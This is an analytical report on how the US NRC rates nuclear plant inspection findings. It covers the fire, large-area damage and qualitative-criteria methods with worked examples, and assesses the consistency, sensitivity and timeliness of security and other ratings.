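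The inspector assigns the deficiency to one of eight categories and then rates the degradation as low or high. It is low if the equipment or procedure would still do its job. The NRC's *Degradation Rating Guidance* (2026) includes these examples:

| Feature | Low degradation | High degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke or heat detectors | Under 10% faulty, with working ones near the combustibles of concern | Over 10% faulty |
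| Sprinklers | Under 10% of heads faulty, with a working one near the combustibles of concern | 10% or more faulty, or the nearest head too far away |
| Carbon dioxide system | Reaches a 50% concentration where the licensee committed to 60% | Cannot reach 40% |
| Foam seal around cables | Under 10% of the required depth missing | Over 10% missing |
| Fire door | Gap of up to 3/8 inch | Propped open, or latch broken |
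| Fire watch during welding | No extinguisher, but a suitable one within 30 feet | No suitable extinguisher nearby |

Since the 2026 revision, a deficiency with low degradation is minor instead of Green. The examples don't cover every case, such as a carbon dioxide system that reaches 45%, so inspectors use professional judgment for the rest. They may also raise a low rating to high because of where the fault is. A small hole in a wall may not stop a gas system from putting out a fire, but if the hole leads to the control room, the gas could drive the operators out.

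If the degradation is high, the inspector answers a set of questions for the category, which the NRC lists in its *Fire Protection Significance Determination Process Worksheets* (2026). In outline, they work like this:

| Category | Minor if | Green if |
|---|---|---|
| Fire prevention and administrative controls | The lapse could not threaten the safe-shutdown strategy | The area has adequate automatic detection and suppression |
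| Fixed detection and suppression | The system can still protect safe-shutdown equipment | – |
| Fire water supply | Enough water would reach the most demanding location | – |
| Barriers that confine a fire | The barrier would still hold, or a faulty door has no safe-shutdown equipment near it | A spreading fire would damage nothing more that matters, or automatic suppression protects either side |
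| Manual firefighting | Another adequate means of suppression is available | – |
| Wrapping around cables or components | – | Automatic detection works, and either suppression or the remaining wrap is adequate |
| Safe shutdown after a fire | The fault affects only equipment the shutdown strategy does not need | The plant can still shut down safely by its chosen strategy |
| Main control room fires | – | The affected components are far enough apart, or the fault lasted an hour or less |

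Many of these outcomes depend on whether another layer of protection remains. If workers leave oily rags in a room with adequate detectors and sprinklers, the finding is Green. A faulty fire hose in the same room is only a minor deficiency, although the sprinklers provide the same backup in both cases.

The questions can end the evaluation early at Green, but no answer can produce a higher colour. If the questions do not end the evaluation, the finding goes on to a numerical estimate.

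### One fire door with two possible faults

Suppose a fire door separates a pump room from a cable room. Neither room has automatic suppression, and a fire that spread from one to the other would damage equipment the plant needs to shut down safely. An inspector finds that the latch is broken, but the door still swings shut.

A broken latch counts as high degradation, so the inspector moves on to the questions about barriers. If the unlatched door could not hold back a fire for long enough, the inspector then confirms that both rooms contain important equipment, that a spreading fire would do further damage, and that there are no sprinklers. Under the next question, a door that closes but does not latch is a Green finding unless it protects an area with a gaseous suppression system, presumably because the gas could escape. The inspector does not have to estimate how often fires start in either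 room.

Suppose instead that workers had wedged the door open. The question about latches does not apply, so the inspector asks whether the equipment in the second room is close enough for a spreading fire to reach. A cable tray runs just inside the doorway, so the answer is yes, and no qualitative questions remain. If the licensee had its own fire risk model, an estimate below 10⁻⁶ could still make the finding Green, provided one of the NRC's senior reactor analysts accepted it. This plant has no such model, so the finding enters the second phase.

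The second phase uses a formula with six factors, which can be written as

ΔCDF = *D* × Σ *f*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*s*ᵢ*n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

*D* reflects how long the fault lasted. For each fire scenario *i*, *f*ᵢ is how often such a fire would start, and *a*ᵢ adjusts that frequency for circumstances such as compensatory measures. The severity factor *s*ᵢ is the share of these fires large enough to do the damage, *n*ᵢ is the chance that nobody extinguishes the fire in time, and *c*ᵢ is the chance that the damage leads to core damage.

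The analyst starts by setting *a*, *s* and *n* to 1, as if every fire were severe and nobody put it out. For a faulty barrier, the analyst adds up the results for the rooms on both sides. Let *D* be 0.1, let fires start in the pump room 2 × 10⁻³ times a year and in the cable room 10⁻³ times a year, and let *c* be 0.1 for both. (All of these numbers are invented.) Then

ΔCDF = 0.1 × (2 × 10⁻³ × 0.1 + 10⁻³ × 0.1) = 3 × 10⁻⁵

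This figure is in the Yellow range, but the analyst uses it only to decide whether to continue. If one fire in ten would be severe enough, the estimate falls to 3 × 10⁻⁶. If there is also a 20% chance that nobody extinguishes such a fire in time, the estimate falls to 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the finding is Green. If that chance is 50% instead, the estimate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the finding needs a more detailed assessment, which could make it White. The NRC lets analysts refine most of the factors in any order and stop once the estimate drops below 10⁻⁶.

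The same calculation can test the qualitative questions. If one of the rooms had sprinklers, the wedged door would have been rated Green at once, without anyone asking how reliable the sprinklers were. On the figures above, that shortcut would give the right answer unless the sprinklers failed more than a third of the time, assuming nothing else could put out the fire. It would be less safe in a room where fires were more frequent or more severe. There is no comparable calculation for checking the tables of examples in the emergency preparedness method.

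Appendix F does not cover every fire finding. Its second phase can account for the fire brigade's ability to put out a fire, but the NRC rates the brigade's failings under Appendix A, the method for reactors at power. There, the NRC can use screening questions to rate some findings without estimating a frequency. Appendix F's calculation does not explicitly cover fires that force operators to abandon the control room, and fire findings at a shut-down reactor go straight to the detailed assessment.

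### Losing a large area of the plant

Appendix L concerns fires and explosions big enough to destroy a large area of the plant. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered licensees, in section B.5.b of its February 2002 order, to prepare strategies for cooling the reactor core and spent fuel and protecting the containment in such an event. The NRC's *Extensive Damage Mitigation Guidelines Significance Determination Process* (2021) links the Appendix L method to the later regulation, 10 CFR 50.155(b)(2).

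The strategies include running a steam-driven pump by hand and spraying water into the spent fuel pool from outside. The NRC's *B.5.b Significance Determination Process* (2009) sets the colour according to how many strategies a deficiency would defeat and what the plant could still do without them.

| Colour | What would fail |
|---|---|
| Green | Any single strategy |
| White | Enough strategies that staff could no longer cool the spent fuel pool, or could no longer inject water into the reactor vessel or steam generators; or the plant's self-powered portable pumping; or much of the planned command and control |
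| Yellow | The licensee has largely failed to establish strategies in a whole area: firefighting, protecting the reactor core or protecting the spent fuel pool |
| Red | The strategies in one of those areas largely fail in an actual event |

A Green finding, or a White one based on strategies or pumping, requires an "unrecoverable" failure, meaning one that staff could not fix or work around in time during the event. Suppose the plant's only portable pump has a flat battery. If staff could replace it within the time allowed for setting up the pump, the fault does not meet even the description of Green. If instead the pump's engine has seized and there is no substitute, the finding is White.

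This resembles the security method's rule of counting the barriers that remain between an opening and vital equipment. In both cases inspectors assume the attack happens and ask what is left. Losing one of three ways to fill or spray the pool is Green, but losing all three is White, because nothing remains to cool the fuel. Losing the portable pump is White by itself, probably because several strategies may depend on it. Otherwise, an inspector might count its loss as the failure of a single strategy.

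The line between White and Yellow is less clear. A plant that has lost every strategy for the spent fuel pool fits the White description, but it has arguably also failed to establish strategies in that area, which would be Yellow. One way to reconcile the two descriptions is to rate a licensee Yellow if it never put proper strategies in place and White if it let them lapse, though people near the plant would be equally exposed in both cases. The NRC describes the examples as "neither exhaustive nor controlling" and says that it kept them few to discourage mechanical ratings.

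Inspectors also record how long the problem lasted, although none of the colour descriptions mentions duration. The NRC has revised Appendix L since 2009, most recently on 30 April 2026, when it reissued many of its rating procedures together (*Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP*, 2026).

### When no other method fits

Appendix M is for findings that no other appendix can handle, whereas the methods for fires and large-area damage were written for particular kinds of event. The appendix grew out of a 2002 review that followed a formal dissent by NRC staff and an audit by the agency's inspector general. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria*, the review showed that the agency needed another way to rate findings whose risk was hard to estimate. The NRC issued the first version of the appendix on 22 December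 2006.

The NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* (October 2024) applies in two cases. Either another appendix directs staff to use it, or staff decide that no other appendix suits the circumstances, for example because the available information would not support a reliable and efficient evaluation. In the second case, a planning meeting of the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel must confirm the choice.

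Appendix K, which covers the risks of maintenance work, gives an example of the first condition. Findings under it go to Appendix M if the licensee assesses those risks only qualitatively, or if the maintenance affects equipment needed to cope with a fire or an earthquake and nobody has analysed that risk quantitatively.

Findings about external flooding show why staff might use the second condition. Suppose a licensee never installed seals where pipes enter two buildings, and a flood high enough to reach the gaps would occur somewhere between once in ten thousand years and once in a million. With the seals, such a flood would have a 1% chance of causing core damage. Without them, the chance is 50%. Writing *f* for the yearly frequency of the flood,

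ΔCDF = *f* × (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.49*f*

With these invented figures, ΔCDF lies between 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the finding could be Green, White or Yellow. Modelling the pumps more precisely would not help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the flood.

The NRC calls this kind of uncertainty epistemic because it comes from gaps in knowledge. The model already includes the randomness of events such as pump failures. Analysts may still be unsure of a number in the model, of an assumption behind it, or of whether the model has left something out. They can test different numbers and assumptions, but they cannot calculate the effect of something missing from the model. Appendix M is meant to deal with these gaps in knowledge.

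The NRC also accepts a rougher judgment so that it can respond sooner. A study of the river might narrow the range of flood frequencies, but the plant would receive no extra inspection during the study.

The NRC's technical basis describes three kinds of finding that staff have rated under Appendix M. Findings about external flooding accounted for part of a temporary rise in its use. Staff also used it for findings about portable emergency equipment, partly because analysts knew little about how reliable the equipment was or how well people would perform outside the control room. The third kind involved radioactive material that a licensee had shipped in the wrong package, which the public radiation method did not yet cover. Staff rated the shipment under Appendix M while they wrote a new part of that method for such cases.

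The NRC does not name the plants in these cases or report the findings' colours or the licensees' objections. The cases show what the method is for, but they are not evidence that its ratings were right or that licensees accepted them.

### The rule against choosing a method by its result

NRC staff may not use Appendix M to change a colour produced by another method just because it looks too high or too low. They must keep that colour and, if they think it would lead to the wrong amount of oversight, seek a deviation from the Action Matrix.

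If managers changed a finding's colour to get a different amount of oversight, nobody could tell whether a White finding reflected the danger or how many inspections someone thought the plant needed. A deviation leaves the original colour in place. The rule applies in both directions, so a licensee cannot ask for a qualitative review merely because a calculation gave an unfavourable result, and an inspector cannot use such a review to make a Green finding White.

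The rule is harder to apply when the calculation is uncertain. If an analyst's first estimate for the missing seals is 4 × 10⁻⁵, the licensee may object that nobody knows the flood frequency well enough. That is a legitimate reason to use Appendix M, but a licensee that just disliked a Yellow rating would make the same argument. The planning panel has to judge the reliability of the method separately from its result. This would be easier if the panel chose the method before anyone produced an estimate, but the NRC does not require that order.

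### From attributes to a colour

Once the panel has approved the method, staff make an initial evaluation to see which colours they can reasonably exclude. They use fairly cautious assumptions, such as giving the licensee little or no credit for recovery actions. Where numbers are unavailable, they may compare the finding with similar ones in another appendix. For the missing seals, even the highest flood frequency gives a ΔCDF below 10⁻⁴, so staff would exclude Red. If a cautious evaluation shows the finding is Green, the process ends.

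Earlier versions called this step a "bounding" evaluation and described it as a worst-case analysis. In 2019 the NRC clarified that staff do not have to choose the most pessimistic value for every input. They must still list the assumptions that most affect the result, test them where practical and identify gaps in the information.

If the finding might be greater-than-Green, staff then consider seven attributes.

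| Attribute | What staff consider | The missing seals |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Whether independent layers of protection remain | One flood could disable redundant pumps together |
| Safety margin | Whether the plant still has enough spare capacity to allow for uncertainty | None against water above the gaps |
| Extent of condition | Whether the problem affects more than one item | Two buildings |
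| Degree of degradation | How badly the equipment or programme has failed | Seals entirely absent |
| Exposure time | How long the problem lasted | Ten years |
| Recovery actions | Whether established actions could limit the harm | Trained staff could bring portable pumps from higher ground |
| Additional attributes | Anything else clearly connected to safety significance | Forecasts would give two days' warning |

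The NRC lists seven considerations for defence in depth, taken from its guide on permanent changes to a plant's licence. Staff ask whether the finding upsets the balance among the layers of defence or makes the plant rely too heavily on procedures instead of equipment. They look for lost redundancy, single causes that could disable several systems, and damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material. They also consider defences against human error and whether the plant still meets the intent of its design criteria.

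The inspectors, engineers and risk analysts who worked on the finding then weigh all of this together. If they think the finding is greater-than-Green, they enter their reasons in a table for the review panel, with a row for each attribute and a space for the colour. Four panel members vote on the colour and any enforcement action, and the official in charge of reactor oversight, or a designee, decides whether there is enough consensus to proceed.

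The panel in the flooding case could choose Yellow because the seals were entirely missing and one flood could disable all the pumps, or White because staff would have two days to set up portable pumps. Green would be harder to defend, but a panel that believed such floods were extremely rare might still choose it. All three colours are consistent with the initial evaluation, and the procedure gives no rule for weighing the two days of warning against the missing seals.

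Staff could also count the same fact twice. The ΔCDF range already assumes that the seals were missing for a whole year, the longest exposure the NRC normally counts. If the panel also treats the ten years of exposure as a reason for a higher colour, it counts one of those years twice. The NRC tells staff to allow for deliberate bias in the initial evaluation and to leave out matters already covered in deciding that there was a performance deficiency, but it does not warn them about overlap between the initial evaluation and the attributes.

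### The rules that the NRC drafted and dropped

In April 2012 the NRC revised Appendix M to give panels a short set of qualitative factors. A marked-up 2018 draft of the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* shows that the older text allowed staff to use the method when risk models could not give a reasonable estimate within 90 days. The older instructions also ruled out developing new models, running experiments or seeking extensive expert advice.

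The Commissioners later asked staff to consider whether the use of qualitative factors needed to be clearer and more predictable. The NRC's draft *Technical Basis for Non-Quantitative Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making* (2016) reported feedback that the existing method may have led to "less than optimal decision making". It proposed ten attributes, including new ones for compliance with regulatory guidelines, the licensee's monitoring of its own performance, and wider weaknesses in areas such as safety culture.

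Each attribute would have low, medium or high importance, depending on how serious the effect was and how many listed criteria it touched. The panel would then adjust the preliminary colour:

- One or two attributes of low importance would leave it unchanged.
- One low and one medium might also leave it unchanged.
- Two of medium importance could raise it.
- Any attribute of high importance should raise it.

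The colour could never go above the limit set by the initial evaluation. If the finding about the missing seals started at White and the limit was Yellow, the complete absence of seals would be highly important and the finding would become Yellow.

These rules would have limited a panel's discretion much more than a blank table, but they had serious faults. Under them, an effect counted as of high importance whenever equipment could no longer do its job. Many findings serious enough to reach the panel involve failed equipment, so the rules would have pushed many of them towards the upper limit, even when the failure was brief or easy to recover from.

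The draft also gave all attributes equal weight "to avoid subjective judgment", but its scoring favoured attributes with more criteria. An attribute's importance rose when more of its criteria applied to a finding. Defence in depth had seven criteria and exposure time had one, so defence in depth could rise from low to high in this way and exposure time could not. Some facts also counted under several attributes. An "unanalysed condition", meaning a plant state that the licensee's safety analysis did not cover, was relevant to defence in depth, compliance and recovery actions. If it was of medium importance under two of these, that one fact could have raised the finding from White to Yellow.

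Staff abandoned the overhaul, citing feedback from inside and outside the agency, improvements elsewhere in the rating process and declining use of Appendix M. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019), issued on 10 January, clarified the entry conditions and extended the method to all cornerstones. It removed the 90-day test and the instruction not to develop new models, and it did not adopt the proposed scoring. The October 2024 version made only editorial changes. The NRC reissued the procedure on 30 April 2026 as part of its change to the test for minor deficiencies. That change did not affect how more serious findings are rated. The NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026), dated 28 August, still listed the October 2024 edition of the supporting technical basis.

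### Does a list without weights constrain the panel?

The list gives panels some guidance, because it is clear how most of its attributes affect the seriousness of a finding. For example, a longer exposure makes a finding more serious, and an established recovery action makes it less serious. If the missing seals were worse than an earlier flooding problem on every attribute, a panel would struggle to justify giving them a lower colour.

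Such clear comparisons are uncommon. Suppose staff rated two findings on the first six attributes, each at one of three levels, and every combination was equally likely. The chance that the first finding would be at least as serious as the second on all six is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. Including the reverse case, and counting ties only once, one finding would be at least as serious on every attribute in about 17% of pairs. To rank the other 83%, the panel would need to know how much each attribute mattered. Real attributes tend to rise and fall together, so the true share of clear comparisons is probably higher. But even a clear comparison doesn't show whether either finding should be White.

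The initial evaluation constrains the panel more. Once staff have ruled out Red for the seals, the panel can choose only among the other three colours. The evaluation works best when staff have numbers to use, so it helps least with findings that nobody can model at all.

Writing down reasons also helps somewhat, because a licensee can challenge a claim that recovery was impossible more easily than a general impression that its programme was weak. For any additional attribute, the NRC asks staff to consider whether other decision-makers would reasonably be expected to raise it too, which should discourage them from adding arguments to justify a colour they have already chosen. But a panel that has already chosen White can usually find attributes to support it, and the completed table would look much the same whether the attributes led to the decision or only justified it afterwards.

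When the panel chooses among the remaining colours, the list mostly documents its judgment. Fixed weights would make ratings more repeatable, but the 2016 draft shows that they can also produce the same mistake in every case. Worked examples for each colour would be a more modest improvement. The 2009 version of Appendix L asked inspectors to record similar attributes, including extent, exposure time and recovery, and then described what Green, White, Yellow and Red findings looked like. A licensee that disagreed with a rating could at least argue that its failure was closer to the Green example than to the White one.

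## How consistently the methods have rated real findings

In practice, inspectors must rate findings whose facts are less clear than those in worked examples, and licensees can dispute the ratings. Three tests help judge how well a method works under these conditions. A method is repeatable if different inspectors given the same facts reach the same colour. It separates findings well if serious ones get higher colours than trivial ones. Its effort is proportionate if the time spent on a rating is reasonable given what depends on it. A method can pass one test and fail another. For example, a rule that rated every finding Green would be repeatable and take no effort, but it would not distinguish serious findings from trivial ones.

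Most of the public evidence concerns security. Federal law requires the NRC to report to Congress each year on its security exercises, and the agency has explained in some detail why it replaced its old security method.

### Two disputed findings from 2022

In the paper that proposed the new method, NRC staff described two findings from 2022 that had helped persuade them the old method could not be fixed. In the first, a member of the public entered a plant's protected area through an unlocked door in an adjacent building. Site security detected the intruder at once and responded. NRC staff then disagreed about which factors to count. Some thought the guidance let them add related lapses that had compounded the problem, which made the finding White. Others thought the guidance was too vague for that and counted only factors directly tied to the deficiency, which made it Green. The NRC settled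 on Green after a good deal of internal work.

In the second case, an inspector found that a licensee had poorly maintained a natural terrain barrier meant to stop vehicles, so an attacker could have driven a bomb past it. The initial rating was White, but the final rating was Green, after NRC and licensee staff put significant effort into the assessment with help from contractors. The old security method did not let staff account for how hard the gap was to notice or how much it weakened the plant's defences. Staff had not used Appendix M for security findings because they believed it did not apply.

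The staff considered both final colours correct but called the effort disproportionate to a Green finding. That criticism relies partly on hindsight. Nobody knew when work on the vehicle barrier began that it would end in Green, and a possible route for a truck bomb seems to justify some effort. The intruder case is more worrying because the staff disagreed about which facts counted, and further investigation would not have settled that.

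The new matrix of exploitability and impact might not have prevented that argument. Suppose inspectors treat the unlocked door as a single human error that let in a member of the public. Exploitability is then Level III, and a medium impact makes the finding White. If they also decide that an attacker could not have predicted the lapse, they average Level III with Level I, and the finding is Green.

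### Two power failures, two colours apart

Two findings about backup power, at different plants, give clearer evidence of inconsistency. In both, the backup power supply for the security systems was out of order for more than a year, much as in the manual's example. Neither licensee recognised how serious the fault was or prioritised the repair.

At one plant the outside power did fail, and the security systems had no power for several hours. NRC staff rated that finding Yellow. At the other, an NRC inspector discovered the fault during a routine inspection, and the finding was Green. Only the Yellow finding could move a plant to a higher column of the Action Matrix.

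The staff had used two different tools from the old method, the event screen for the Yellow finding and the worksheet for the Green one. The two licensees had behaved in much the same way, and only a power cut separated them. Analysts who rate equipment findings by ΔCDF try to exclude that sort of luck, although someone could defend the gap between the colours by arguing that an actual loss of protection is worse than a possible one.

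Under the new method, staff rated both findings White.

### A trial on 35 past findings

Those two ratings came from a trial in which the staff applied the draft method to 35 old findings. These were the 2024 security findings that inspectors had rated with the screen or the worksheet, plus selected findings from 2020 to 2023 that had gone through the screen. The new colour matched the old one in 33 cases, all except the two backup-power findings.

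The 33 matches are weaker support for the new method than they appear, because the staff had just described the old method as subjective and liable to overstate significance. Reproducing unreliable colours would not clearly be a success. Even if the old colours were reliable, the main reason to adopt a new method would be to save effort, and the staff said they could not quantify the saving.

The best defence of the trial is that people settled the disputed old colours after long argument, so a method that gives the same colours without the argument would be an improvement even if it never changed a rating. But this defence covers only the findings that people argued about. An inspector can rate a finding Green without any panel reviewing it, and a Green may have gone undisputed because nobody looked at it again.

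The trial would also have been easy to pass if most of the 35 findings were Green, and the staff's paper does not break them down by colour. If 30 were Green, a rule that rated everything Green would have matched 86% of them, against 94% for the new method. The set was probably harder than a random sample, though, because the staff included older findings from the screen, which had produced most of the security ratings above Green.

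The trial did not measure whether two inspectors, working separately from the same file, would choose the same colour under the new method. Such disagreement was the problem in the intruder case. The NRC manual on developing rating methods recommends a feasibility review, preferably with real examples, after which staff should consider a pilot. Giving each of the 35 files to several inspectors who had not seen the original rating would have tested repeatability directly and taken fairly little work.

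### The NRC's own measure of repeatability

Each year the NRC scores itself on the "predictability and repeatability" of its ratings. According to the NRC's *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*, all seven greater-than-Green findings issued that year passed. To pass, a finding needs enough documentation for an independent auditor to trace the reasoning and conclude that the colour is "reasonably justifiable". The auditor does not rate the finding again, and two people can reasonably justify different colours, as the staff did over the unlocked door. The auditor reviews only greater-than-Green findings, so this check could not have caught the Green rating for the failed backup power.

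For a while it was unclear whether anyone was doing even these audits. The NRC reported that all 17 of the greater-than-Green findings from 2015 had passed. The agency's Inspector General, an independent watchdog within the NRC, then asked for the audit records. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Significance Determination Process for Reactor Safety* (2016) reported that managers could not produce any. Some staff had never heard of the requirement, and some who had could not say who did the audits or whether they had happened. NRC management generally agreed with the report's four recommendations, and Baker's *Status of Recommendations* (2020) recorded the last of them as closed. The audit of the 2022 findings does have a supporting memorandum, but it is not public.

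Other reviewers have looked at the oversight process more broadly. The NRC's *ROP Evaluation* lists reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, on reactor oversight in 2006 and on regional differences in 2013. The NRC describes outside evaluations as generally favourable, with suggestions for improvement. No title on the list is about ratings in emergency preparedness or radiation protection, and the 2016 audit covered only the three cornerstones that rely on risk models.

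*Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024* (Aird, 2025) reports that an internal audit found Region III, one of the NRC's regional offices, was applying the oversight process effectively and uniformly, though the auditors made eight recommendations about the agency-wide guidance. Outsiders now have fewer regular ways to learn of problems or report them. The NRC ended its regular surveys of outside opinion after 2011. It also suspended the staff's annual self-assessment report to the Commissioners for 2024 and 2025 and published short summaries instead. It still takes comments at public meetings.

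### How many findings rise above Green

Security is the only qualitative area with its own yearly count in these reports. The 2015 figures come from Tabirian (2016), *NRC's 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings*, the 2023 figures from that year's NRC report to Congress, and the 2025 figures from the latest edition of the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*. The totals include a few violations at two nuclear fuel facilities. These violations receive severity levels instead of colours, and Level IV is the least serious.

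| Year | Security inspections | Findings | Green or Severity Level IV | White, Yellow or Red | More serious than Severity Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 242 | 138 | 136 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 184 | 168 | 166 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 162 | 64 | 62 | 0 | 2 |

The NRC does not publish details of security findings rated above Green, because those details could help an attacker. Outsiders can therefore count these findings but cannot check whether they should have been rated above Green.

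The published totals are less helpful for the other qualitative areas. The NRC's *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations* gives 443 Green findings and 14 above Green for all seven cornerstones together, with no separate figures for emergency preparedness or radiation protection. About 3% of all findings were therefore above Green. In security, 2 of 163 were, or just over 1%. If the two reports cover the same findings, 12 of the 294 findings outside security were above Green, or about 4%.

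That gap may be real, but it is weak evidence. If the 14 ratings above Green had been assigned to findings at random, security would have received two or fewer of them about 7% of the time. The zero for 2025 is even weaker evidence, because at the overall 2023 rate, a set of 57 coloured findings would contain none above Green in about one year out of six.

The number of findings also depends on how thoroughly inspectors look. The 2025 total was 48% lower than the year before, which implies about 123 findings in 2024, but inspections fell by only 10%. The NRC attributes much of the drop to fewer findings about cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and some of it to its shift towards more risk-informed inspection. In June 2025 it also told security inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples unless a licensee's performance was deficient. Cybersecurity still accounted for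 41 of the 61 findings at power plants that year. Comparisons with later years will be harder because, under the 2026 revisions, many findings once rated Green are now rated minor, and some once rated White are now rated Green.

### Good plants, insensitive methods or reluctant raters

One explanation for so many Green findings is that plants are well run. They have had decades to fix their programmes, and a licensee that expects regular inspections has good reason to find problems first. Citing the Action Matrix as support would be circular, because the matrix depends on the colours. The mock attacks are better evidence, because they test whether the guards can stop an attacker. Most plants do well on this measure. Of the 33 exercises the NRC held in 2025, 30 were effective, two were ineffective and one was marginal, meaning that the guards prevented the loss of the complete target set but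 lost part of it.

The same exercises also show that the colours are insensitive to how well guards perform. All 26 findings from force-on-force inspections in 2015 were Green, and so were the findings for all eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025, so nobody could tell from the colours which plants' guards had failed. The NRC does return to such plants. One of its 18 force-on-force inspections in 2023 was a return visit for an ineffective exercise in 2021, but an outsider could not have learned the reason for the visit from the plant's colours. Because Green is now the set colour for an ineffective exercise, future counts will not show how serious these failures are.

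The Green rating for the failed backup power also suggests low sensitivity, because the staff later decided that such a failure should be White.

A third possibility is that NRC staff are reluctant to rate findings above Green. They have some reason to be, because an inspector can move on after a Green rating, whereas a proposed White rating leads to a panel, a chance for the licensee to respond and often months of work. The 2022 figures are some evidence against reluctance at the panel stage. That year the NRC completed nine ratings that had begun as potentially greater-than-Green, and it issued seven greater-than-Green findings. The agency also sometimes uses the higher colours for security, since two reactors spent time in Column 3 in 2023 because of security findings. But these figures would not show reluctance among inspectors who never propose White.

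The checks on ratings are also likely to correct more ratings that are too high than too low. Licensees contest colours they think are too high, and the repeatability audit covers only colours above Green. Staff who think a finding deserves more than Green can ask for a review board, but nobody routinely samples Green findings to see whether some should have been White. Low sensitivity has the most direct evidence, at least for security. Good performance probably explains much of the rest, and the published figures are not enough to determine how much reluctance adds.

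### The 255-day goal

The NRC's main measure of effort is elapsed time. It adopted the 255-day goal for final ratings in 2020. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that under the earlier 90-day goal, the NRC sometimes did not start counting days until most of the work was done. In 2015, the agency completed 15 of 17 ratings on time and scored that result red.

Under the new goal, the NRC rated its own timeliness yellow in its *Calendar Year 2020 ROP Self-Assessment Metrics Report* and in the 2021 edition. It did so again in 2022, when three of nine final ratings were late, all three for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Three more were late in 2023, for Browns Ferry, Columbia and V.C. Summer. The Columbia case has a 2021 case number and ended in June 2023, so it took at least 17 months.

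NRC staff reviewed 17 potentially greater-than-Green findings from 2018 onwards to find out what was delaying them, and *NEI Comments on Significance Determination Process Timeliness* (Riti, 2022) gave the response of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Eleven of the 17 had missed the timeliness goal. The causes included slow decisions about what the performance deficiency was, investigations, new kinds of problem such as cybersecurity, and the time needed to review information from licensees. Another cause was disagreement over how to interpret flowcharts, which counts against the qualitative methods because flowcharts are supposed to make rating quick.

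The industry was not convinced that there was a problem. Riti argued that accuracy mattered more than speed, and cited at least three cases in which the final rating was not greater-than-Green after licensees supplied technical evaluations or other information. The letter proposed measuring time only from when the NRC issued the performance deficiency. It also suggested excluding findings that staff already expected to be late, which would have made the measure much easier to meet.

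The NRC accepted some of this. It still counts time from the date of identification, but it now stops counting when it has to pause a rating for a reason outside the oversight process. It also now requires staff in every cornerstone to use the planning process that includes the Inspection Finding Review Board. The industry had opposed encouraging staff to send out findings as "preliminary greater-than-Green" before choosing a colour, and the NRC dropped that idea.

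Timeliness was back on target in 2024. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) does not list it among the five measures that missed their targets in 2025. Some of the improvement may come from stopping the clock. There were also fewer difficult cases to finish in 2025, because no security findings were rated above Green.

The number of days a rating takes is a poor guide to effort, since a file can sit untouched for months. NRC staff logged about 13,000 hours on the significance determination process in 2014, roughly what six or seven people work in a year. That figure left out branch chiefs and division directors, who did not charge their time to the process. The Inspector General's auditors found that the agency did not know how much work each step took. The NRC's own analysis, which also left out managers' time, suggested that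 total hours had risen since 2001 while the number of findings had fallen. Without better records, nobody can tell whether a disputed rating takes more work for a security finding than for a pump finding.

The NRC also limits effort by letting inspectors drop some issues early. They can do this when they expect an issue to be of very low significance, it is unclear whether the licensee broke a requirement, and settling the question would take a lot of work. Aird reports that this option once covered only questions about a plant's licensing basis, and that the agency has widened it to include the plant's design basis and regulatory requirements. Industry representatives had asked for the option in security, and the NRC replied that it already applied there. Members of the public who commented on the new security method instead urged the agency to keep the screening robust enough to maintain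 confidence that plants were secure.

### Do risk models do any better?

Ratings based on ΔCDF have many of the same difficulties. Of the 11 late findings in the timeliness review, six were in emergency preparedness, radiation protection and security. The other five must have come from the cornerstones that rely on risk models. Riti's letter does not give the split for the six on-time findings, so either group could have had the higher share of late findings. If all six were in the qualitative areas, half of the findings there were late, as was every finding in the modelled areas. If all six were in the modelled areas, 45% of the findings there were late, as was every qualitative finding.

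Even in the cornerstones that use risk models, inspectors had trouble with a step that comes before any modelling. In 2016 they told the Inspector General's auditors that they could not tell from the guidance whether a deficiency was minor. One question was whether it could "lead to a more significant safety concern", and some inspectors said they had to rely on experience. Others pointed out that the cornerstones' objectives are so broad that almost any deficiency could be made to look harmful to one. The recommendation to clarify these questions was the last of the four to close, in 2020, and the NRC rewrote the test for minor deficiencies again in 2026.

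Once analysts do calculate ΔCDF, they can still disagree about the colour. White and Yellow each cover a factor of ten. Suppose two analysts' estimates for the same finding differ by a factor *k*, no larger than ten, and the lower estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in the White range on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the higher estimate falls in the Yellow range is then

P(different colours) = log₁₀ *k*

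The analysts choose different colours 30% of the time when their estimates differ by a factor of two, and 48% of the time when the factor is three. Differences of that size arise easily. In the earlier pump example, doubling the time the pump was out of service doubled ΔCDF and moved the finding from White to Yellow.

It would therefore be unfair to reject the qualitative methods merely because inspectors sometimes disagree. It is more useful to compare how people can resolve disagreements under each method. Two analysts who disagree about the pump can put each other's assumptions into the model, see which one changes the colour, and look for evidence on that assumption. The staff who disagreed about the unlocked door could not do this, because the guidance did not specify which lapses to include in the rating.

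## Whether a colour means the same in every area

The NRC rated 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. About 35% of them came from its inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety, according to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). The agency enters these colours in the same Action Matrix as the colours for pumps and valves, which invites an argument:

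1. The NRC counts colours from different cornerstones together when it decides how closely to oversee a plant.
2. A given colour brings much the same oversight whichever cornerstone it comes from.
3. If the NRC responds to two findings in the same way because of their significance, they should be equal in some respect that justifies the response.
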